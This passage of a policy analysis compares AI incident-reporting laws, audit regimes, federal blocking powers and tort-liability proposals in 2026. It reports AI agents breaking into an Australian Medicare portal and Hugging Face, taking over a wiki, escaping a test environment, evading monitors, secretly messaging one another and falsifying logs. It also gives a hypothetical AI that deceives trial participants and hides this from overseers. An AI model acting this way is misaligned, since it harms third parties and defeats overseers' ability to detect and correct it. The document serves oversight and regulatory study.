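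The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports. Most of the safety documents go to the AI Office, not the public.

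| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models; incident reports only for models with systemic risk |
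| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | As in California | Summary of training data, and summaries of some safety documents under the Code |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
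| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | No protection in the act itself | Protects staff, contractors and former staff who report breaches |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | European Commission |
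| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. A company might willingly pay that to hide something embarrassing, so the state laws depend more on the damage that a public finding of dishonesty would do.

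Disclosure rules also depend on staff who will speak up. California's SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees for telling regulators or their employer about a violation of the act, or about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a contractor who comes across a frightening test result does not qualify. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists RAISE as one of the few frameworks with no whistleblower protection, so New York staff must rely on general employment law. The EU's whistleblower rules are the broadest and sometimes cover disclosure to the public, but they probably do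 little to protect an engineer in San Francisco.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government later tabled emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened next.

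OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government said the agent had reached no personal information, but officials were not confident they knew what it had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

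The table below counts each deadline from August 12, the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the breach. It treats New York's law as if it had already been in force.

| Law and deadline | Report due by | How late the email of September 10 was | Would the breach have been in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | August 27 | 14 days | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | August 15 | 26 days | Almost certainly not |
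| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 days | Arguable |

The breach falls outside both American laws because nobody died or was injured, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, although OpenAI did not notice it breaking into someone else's server. Even if the agent had concealed the breach from OpenAI, the laws would have covered it only if a state official concluded that a breach involving health statistics showed a materially increased risk of mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

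The European rules come closer to covering the breach, because the Code's list of serious incidents includes cyberattacks that involve a provider's model. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, since Australia's deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". It could also argue that an internal research agent was not a model on the European market.

A stricter definition of an incident would have solved only part of the problem. By August 12, 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had already passed, and a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies discover breaches sooner. To shorten that period, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents better. The reports would also have gone to Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of the three laws contains a general duty to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have met every deadline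 without telling Canberra.

### What the laws have produced so far

The larger hack of Hugging Face had already shown how little SB 53's incident rule covers. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had been more cautious in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the hack might count as deception and that OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke such an attack, but they doubted that the hack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

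In late August, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified their logs. That is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had in July, though it doesn't settle the point about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena had predicted that a regulator often could not tell whether an incident met the definition without the information a report is supposed to supply.

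The public learned of the year's best-known incidents from company statements and the press, not from mandatory reports. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI then chose to explain its role. Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, which the company had known about for weeks, according to CTech. California's emergency office may also have received confidential reports, and the state must begin publishing annual summaries, without company names, in 2027. But in August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

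No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. By September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, according to Mission Local. SB 53's clearest effect has been on other legislatures, since New York and Illinois modelled their laws on it.

### Companies write their own promises

SB 53 requires a framework but sets no standard for how good it must be. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply with a framework that promises very little. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a precise commitment is easier to break.

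Defenders can answer that the company must at least do what it says, and that outsiders can check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tried this twice. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the special safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026). In September the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The second complaint is harder to dismiss as a misreading, because anyone can check whether a promised document is on the website. The group could make these specific accusations only because OpenAI had made its commitments in public.

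The reports on internal use have a similar weakness. The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company that assesses less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum requirements rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them carelessly. New York could reduce this problem by using its rule-making power to specify what an adequate report contains. But officials might set a standard before anyone knows which tests work, and companies would then keep running poor tests because the rules require them.

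### Redactions and missing details

SB 53 lets a company black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The state's annual report on incidents must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack, a legal database.

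Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of how an agent broke into a server could help somebody repeat the attack. But readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. The usual remedy is to let an official read the original. New York's first version would have given the public a redacted safety plan and the attorney general the complete one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's five-year rule also helps, because an investigator can demand the full text after an accident and compare it with what the company published.

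Incident reports have a different problem. Arnold and Llerena say state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. California would not have learned from such a report how hard it was to escape OpenAI's test environment, how long the company took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings. METR and Redwood could not fill all of these gaps. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Arnold and Llerena therefore want officials to have their own investigative powers. They would also require companies to report surprising capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, with short reports for most events to limit the work involved.

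### Information without the power to act

If California had received a complete and honest report on the Hugging Face hack within a day, its emergency office could have passed the report on, but SB 53 gives the office no power to make OpenAI stop using the models. Arnold and Llerena think that a report that stays in a state agency with limited authority costs nearly as much as a useful one and achieves very little. They are puzzled that some state laws restrict what officials can share about internal models, when the federal government would have to deal with any national security threat.

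In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend disclosure as a first step. They argue that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait, so a law that produces evidence helps them write a better law next. They accept that more legislation should follow SB 53, and that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

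Events since July give this reply some support. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. In November the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Information did influence a government and a company that had resisted stricter rules. However, most of that information came from the victim, the press and OpenAI's voluntary statements, so these events are better evidence for the value of disclosure than for the laws that now require it.

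The response also took months. Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach in September, plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A government can tolerate that delay after a break-in that exposed some health statistics, but if an agent had got into the controls of a power grid, somebody would have needed the authority to shut the agent down that day.

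## Audits and the power to stop a release

An official who reads a company's safety report usually can't tell whether it is true. For example, a company might write that its monitors caught nearly all of a new model's misbehaviour during testing, but leave out the worst runs or test only easy cases. An independent auditor can check the claim by counting the caught and missed cases in the test logs.

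How far an audit limits the company depends on who hires the auditor, what the auditor can see, what counts as passing, who reads the result and what happens to a company that fails.

### The audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire a third-party auditor each year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, but not whether it has met the separate duty to report incidents.

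Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813, "Independent verification organizations", on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating expert auditors and procedures for suspending bad ones, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version with a commission that would have written a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard for audits, but the final law omits the commission and both standards. The law does give developers a mild incentive to be audited, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model may consider an audit, though the audit does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO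 Dive.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than either state. Sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, it would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers would also need continuous assessment by a verifier, a private organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This second requirement would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

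### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the company chooses and pays its auditor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) illustrates the risk with the period before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and many shaky mortgage-backed securities received top grades.

Illinois prohibits the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and prohibits any payment that depends on the audit's result. An auditor can obey both rules and still be lenient with a company that will decide next year whether to hire it again.

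The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. A verifier could therefore lose all its clients over one bad approval. But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only people seriously injured in the disaster, or representatives of the injured or dead, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, since a single lawsuit could ruin them. With it, however, a verifier that was merely careless would never have to compensate its victims.

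Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation with independent standards and long experience of how products fail. Manufacturers pay for its tests too, so payment by the company need not ruin an audit. But Underwriters Laboratories began with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when a faulty product burned down a building, and AI auditors have no such backer. A government could instead assign auditors and bill the companies, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act does this.

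### What the auditor can see

Illinois entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including the full text of documents the company published with redactions. The company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These restrictions protect secrets from theft, but they also make it harder for auditors to notice that a document has changed since their last visit.

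The FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and computer systems. This would matter a great deal for the model that evades its monitors, because auditors could ask the safety team which tests the company skipped and then run them on the model, whereas documents alone would show only the tests the company ran. Verifiers would also have to report any important limits on their access. METR already gets this kind of access at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent.

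### What counts as passing

The Illinois audit measures a company largely against its own safety framework, so a company that promised little can pass easily.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and verifiers would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard could permit a lot of danger. If a model's expected benefits were worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a verifier who only compared expected values would pass the model as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 5 percent. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 4 percent chance from a 6 percent chance, so the result would depend on the verifier's guess.

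The definition also counts benefits no matter who receives them. A company's customers might receive most of the $50 billion while everyone else shared the risk. Because the bill prescribes no formula, verifiers could apply the test more cautiously, but the Under Secretary would have to approve their methods.

### Who reads the report

An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the company may keep the redactions even when officials ask to see the report. If the auditor found that the monitors had failed and the company called the details a trade secret, the attorney general might see only the company's explanation for redacting them.

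Federal officials would see more under the FRONTIER Act. A company that redacted its yearly audit would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. A verifier would submit each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not read it first and press for softer wording. By contrast, the auditors that companies promised to hire under the September accord report to the companies' own directors.

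### What happens after a bad audit

If an audit under the Illinois act shows that a company broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives nobody the power to delay a release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that received a critical report from its verifier would have 14 days to describe the repairs it had made or planned to make. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the repairs were enough, and the company would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary. A company that refused to take part in this process could face fines of up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the recommended repairs, so a company could reply that it planned to release the model unchanged.

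If a company's framework ruled out releasing a model that evades its monitors, the US attorney general could still seek an injunction to make the company comply, and a court might then block the release. A company could avoid this by promising less in its framework, as long as it met any minimum the Under Secretary had set.

### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokers. It writes rules for its members, examines them and can fine or expel them. An AI version could employ specialists a government agency might struggle to hire, and it could discipline developers, not just report on them.

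According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea of a national AI regulator. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that the idea was flawed.

Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because of the public institutions above it. It enforces laws that Congress passed and industry standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, concludes that self-regulation can be a small part of a larger regulatory system but cannot replace it.

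Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with the SEC overseeing it. The group expects an AI version without a public agency overseeing it to be weaker still.

The industry's structure is another reason for doubt. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income. An AI body might have half a dozen large members, each supplying much of its money and expertise. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers have a better claim to independence, because a public official would license them and could revoke the licence. But a company could choose a lenient verifier, whereas a broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA.

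### Blocking power in three federal proposals

Obernolte and Trahan first released a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed a licensed verifier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary lists fines and injunctions but no power for officials to block a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it did too little to keep Americans safe.

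*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, days after the Hugging Face hack became public. The bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who concluded that a model posed such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

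In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. Stan reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

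| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A court, if the company broke its duties under the act | Secretary of Commerce | The federal government |
| What the order could cover | Whatever broke those duties | Training, release and internal use | Release |
| Time limit | Up to the court | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None reported |
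| How a company could object | In the same court case | Hearing at the department, then federal court | Federal court |
| Type of power | No veto for officials | Veto | Veto |
| Latest reported stage | Discussion draft; its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act | In committee | Under negotiation, with no published text in mid-September |

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models. That month LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees.

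None of the proposals would give officials a general power to tell companies what to do. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could specify fixes that would make a model acceptable, but the company could always leave the model switched off instead of making them. The order could also cover internal use, whereas a ban on release alone would still let company insiders use the model.

As worded, the FRONTIER Act would allow an order to apply only to particular people or purposes. A Secretary could forbid public use of a model while leaving government agencies free to use it. The government could not make the company supply the model, but a company that had lost its other customers might find it hard to refuse.

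### How an emergency order would work

Suppose the Secretary served an order on March 1, after a verifier reported that the model could evade its monitors. This first order would be provisional and would need only a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary decided there was no time.

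If the company asked for a hearing on March 3, the Secretary would have to hold it and decide by April 2. The department would have to show the company its evidence and prove that the evidence was adequate, though the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, so an order issued on April 2 would expire on July 1. Each renewal would need new findings based on the facts at that time. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

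No court could review the suspension until the final order, except to decide whether the law itself was constitutional. After that order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to speed up the case but would have no deadline for ruling. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Even a company that won might fall weeks or months behind its rivals.

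The meaning of "imminent" could also be disputed. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster would be far off. A Secretary could use that reading against many powerful models. A company would argue that "imminent" must mean more than this, and a court would have to decide.

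### Dangerous powers and toothless audits

Opponents of blocking authority can fairly call it the regulator's most dangerous tool. A dishonest official with a veto can do more harm than an auditor who misleads the public, because the official can stop a company's main product. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. An official might never need to issue an order, because a company that feared one might agree to a private request.

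Supporters reply that disclosure and audits have little force without the power to stop a release. Even if an Illinois auditor proved that the monitors had failed, the managers could publish the finding and release the model the next day.

The supporters have the better argument where a disaster could be sudden and irreversible. Without a new blocking power, companies would also remain exposed to the government's existing powers, which the Commerce Department used to suspend Anthropic's models in June. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and expiry dates, and would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they could still cite some other reason. Letting a judge review provisional orders within days would make the power safer without slowing its use much.

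Most faults an audit finds will not be emergencies, and the FRONTIER Act lets the company's managers decide what to do about them. Congress could let the Under Secretary delay a release until the company had made the repairs its verifier recommended. That would still be a veto, since the company could drop the model instead of repairing it, but officials would use it far more often than an emergency order, and each use would give them another chance to show favouritism.

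A Secretary could also abuse the power by ignoring a verifier's report of imminent danger to help a friendly company. The bill would require the Secretary to report every order to Congress within three days, but not to report or publicly explain a decision to let a dangerous model run.

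## Liability: courts and juries as a check

The FRONTIER Act would give the public no way to overrule a Commerce Secretary who ignored a warning about a dangerous model. But anyone the model later injured would not need the Secretary's permission to sue the company that built it. A company that expects to lose such lawsuits has a reason to be careful even when no official is monitoring it.

Most of these cases would fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving and medical malpractice, but not broken contracts. In the United States it is mainly state law. Judges developed it case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. A judge decides what the law requires, and a jury usually decides what happened and how much the defendant must pay.

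Advocates value liability because it is decentralised. A president can tell one agency to leave a friendly company alone, but can't stop every person the company's model might injure from suing. A company that persuades a judge in Texas may still lose before a judge and jury in California. Developers don't need a court's permission to release a model, so no official can punish a critic by withholding it. Premise 5 is therefore easier to defend for liability than for a blocking power. However, managers can still release a model they know to be dangerous and accept the risk of losing in court.

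### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge reasonable care quite narrowly, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company had skipped a standard safety test, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all. The injured person must identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make such a model safe.

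Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one causes even if one took reasonable care. It applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create large risks however careful people are. In the usual example, a company blasting with dynamite must pay if rubble hits a passer-by, even if it followed every safety rule.

The law on defective products is less strict than it sounds. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that someone suing over a bad design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. That raises the same problem as negligence. Product law also applies only to things a company sells, so it would not cover a model that a developer runs internally.

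Under current law, a frontier developer, like a driver, is liable for harm only if it was negligent, whereas a blasting company is liable even if it was careful. Weil thinks judges have the power to classify the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, as blasting is, but he doesn't expect them to without more persuasion.

Negligence may still be more useful than Weil suggests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed their safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. If that is true, a victim could name several precautions that OpenAI failed to take. Safety frameworks and audits also help, because when a company breaks a published promise,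 the promise is evidence of what it considered a reasonable precaution. Negligence law is much less useful when a company did everything its rivals do and its model still caused harm.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that courts had refused to extend this protection to chatbots and that the chatbot company Character.AI had settled.

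### Weil's proposal

Even strict liability fails if the harm is too large for the company to pay for, or if nobody is left to sue, as with human extinction. A company whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families, and its owners would lose only their shares.

Weil's answer combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages (money awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter). His paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to "pull forward" the cost of catastrophes that no court could deal with. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse, the company would pay for both the harm it did and the catastrophe it risked. Weil was still presenting this framework in February 2026, at a talk announced by Harvard College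 (2026).

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

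The insurance requirement is meant for companies whose managers think the danger isn't real. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do. The company could release the model only if an insurer agreed to cover that amount or investors supplied enough capital for the company to cover it itself. Insurers lose money when they underestimate risks, so Weil expects them to be more cautious than developers.

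The insurance requirement is much less decentralised than the rest of the plan. Weil told Filan that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), several nonprofits cite a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. An official who demanded coverage for the worst case would in effect ban any model capable of a catastrophe, and one free to set the amount would have something close to a licensing power. Weil concedes that the requirement is a hybrid of liability and regulation.

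Congress handled the same difficulty differently for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance but capped their liability, so the public bears any costs above the cap. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested the act as a possible model for AI, and they see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil objects that a cap, though sensible if the aim is to compensate victims, removes the incentive to prevent the disasters that matter most.

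### The formula and a worked example

The drug trial charges the full $2 billion to one accident. That is the right amount only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had one chance in ten, the company could expect to pay just $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. A formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* corrects for this:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

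- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, meaning their probability multiplied by their cost.
- CP is the harm the plaintiff actually suffered.
- CT is the total harm of the compensable kind that the company should have expected to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury would also have halved the risk, EP is 1.
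- EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harms the model might cause.

Suppose a company releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $50 million of harm, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe (N) is $10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000, or $10 million. The expected harm from the accident (CT) is $50 million ÷ 1,000, or $50,000. If the accident happens, the harm to all the victims together (CP) is $50 million, which is 1,000 times CT. If this is the only compensable accident the model could cause, EP and EA are equal and do not affect the award. The award is then $10 million × 1,000, or $10 billion.

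Dividing the expected catastrophic harm by the probability of the accident gives the same figure more quickly: $10 million ÷ 0.001 = $10 billion. Because the company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $10 billion, it should treat the risk as a $10 million cost before the release, the same as the risk's expected cost to everyone else.

Weil is not quite consistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but later writes that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system "has actually done". If CT were actual harm, it would be $50 million and the award only $10 million. The company would then expect to pay $10,000 for a $10 million risk, so he must need the definition based on expected harm.

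The last part of the formula, EP ÷ EA, deals with accidents that have little to do with catastrophe. If only half of the precautions that would have prevented this accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely, a simple discount would cut the award from $10 billion to $5 billion. Weil's formula does this only if the accident's connection to catastrophe is half as strong as the average, and it then assigns the rest of the charge to the company's other possible accidents. If every accident the model could cause had the same weak connection, EP ÷ EA would equal 1 and the award would stay at $10 billion.

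### What the Constitution allows and what a company can pay

An award of $10 billion on $50 million of harm is a ratio of 200 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a Utah jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages, when the victims' compensation was $1 million, violated the insurer's right to due process. The Court set no absolute limit, but said that few awards with a ratio above single digits would be constitutional, and that 1 to 1 might be the most a court could allow when the compensation was already substantial, as $50 million certainly is.

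The table shows how much of the $10 million risk the company would have to take into account under each award.

| Award | Ratio to the $50 million of harm | Amount | Expected cost to the company before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's formula | 200 to 1 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| The same, with a connection half as strong as the average | 100 to 1 | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Highest single-digit ratio | 9 to 1 | $450 million | $450,000 |
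| Equal to compensation | 1 to 1 | $50 million | $50,000 |

With a 9 to 1 ratio, the company would disregard more than 95 percent of the risk it was creating for other people.

Some precedents are more favorable to Weil. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. So courts may consider harm that might have happened. But in 2007, in a case about a smoker's death, the Court said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

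Existing law also usually requires malice or recklessness before a court can award punitive damages. Weil calls changing this a "much heavier lift" than getting courts to accept strict liability. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the times when wrongdoers escape being sued, whether or not they acted maliciously, but the courts did not follow them. Weil therefore puts more hope in legislatures. A state can drop the malice requirement by statute, and he thinks a statute that gave companies clear warning might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. Such a statute might still not satisfy the 2007 rule.

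Whether a developer could pay $10 billion depends on its size. Anthropic raised about eight times that when it listed its shares, so it could pay, though not comfortably, since it also owes $70 billion for computing within a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would go bankrupt.

Rarer accidents make this worse. If the accident in the example had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil acknowledges this. He writes that if there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes a thousand times larger than the biggest insurable loss. If insurers cover losses up to $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, the size of the catastrophe in the example. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion.

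California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages, because insurance would weaken the punishment. Both states would have to change that rule for the punitive damages and insurance in Weil's plan to work together.

### The lawsuits of 2026

The biggest recent cases look quite different from the drug trial. State governments brought most of them, and the plaintiffs mainly want a judge to order companies to change what they do.

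| Case | Who sued | Main claims | What they want | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI, filed November 16 | State attorney general | Unfair business practices; public nuisance | Orders to change its practices, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | No ruling |
| Public Citizen and others v. five AI developers, filed November 12 | Four nonprofits | Unfair business practices; public nuisance | An order against further frontier development | No ruling |
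| Florida v. OpenAI, filed June 1 | State attorney general | Deceptive practices; public nuisance | Among other things, no new models without outside oversight | Request for that order pending in November |
| Eight separate state cases against OpenAI, filed in October | State attorneys general | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Penalties, and limits on self-improving models | No ruling reported |

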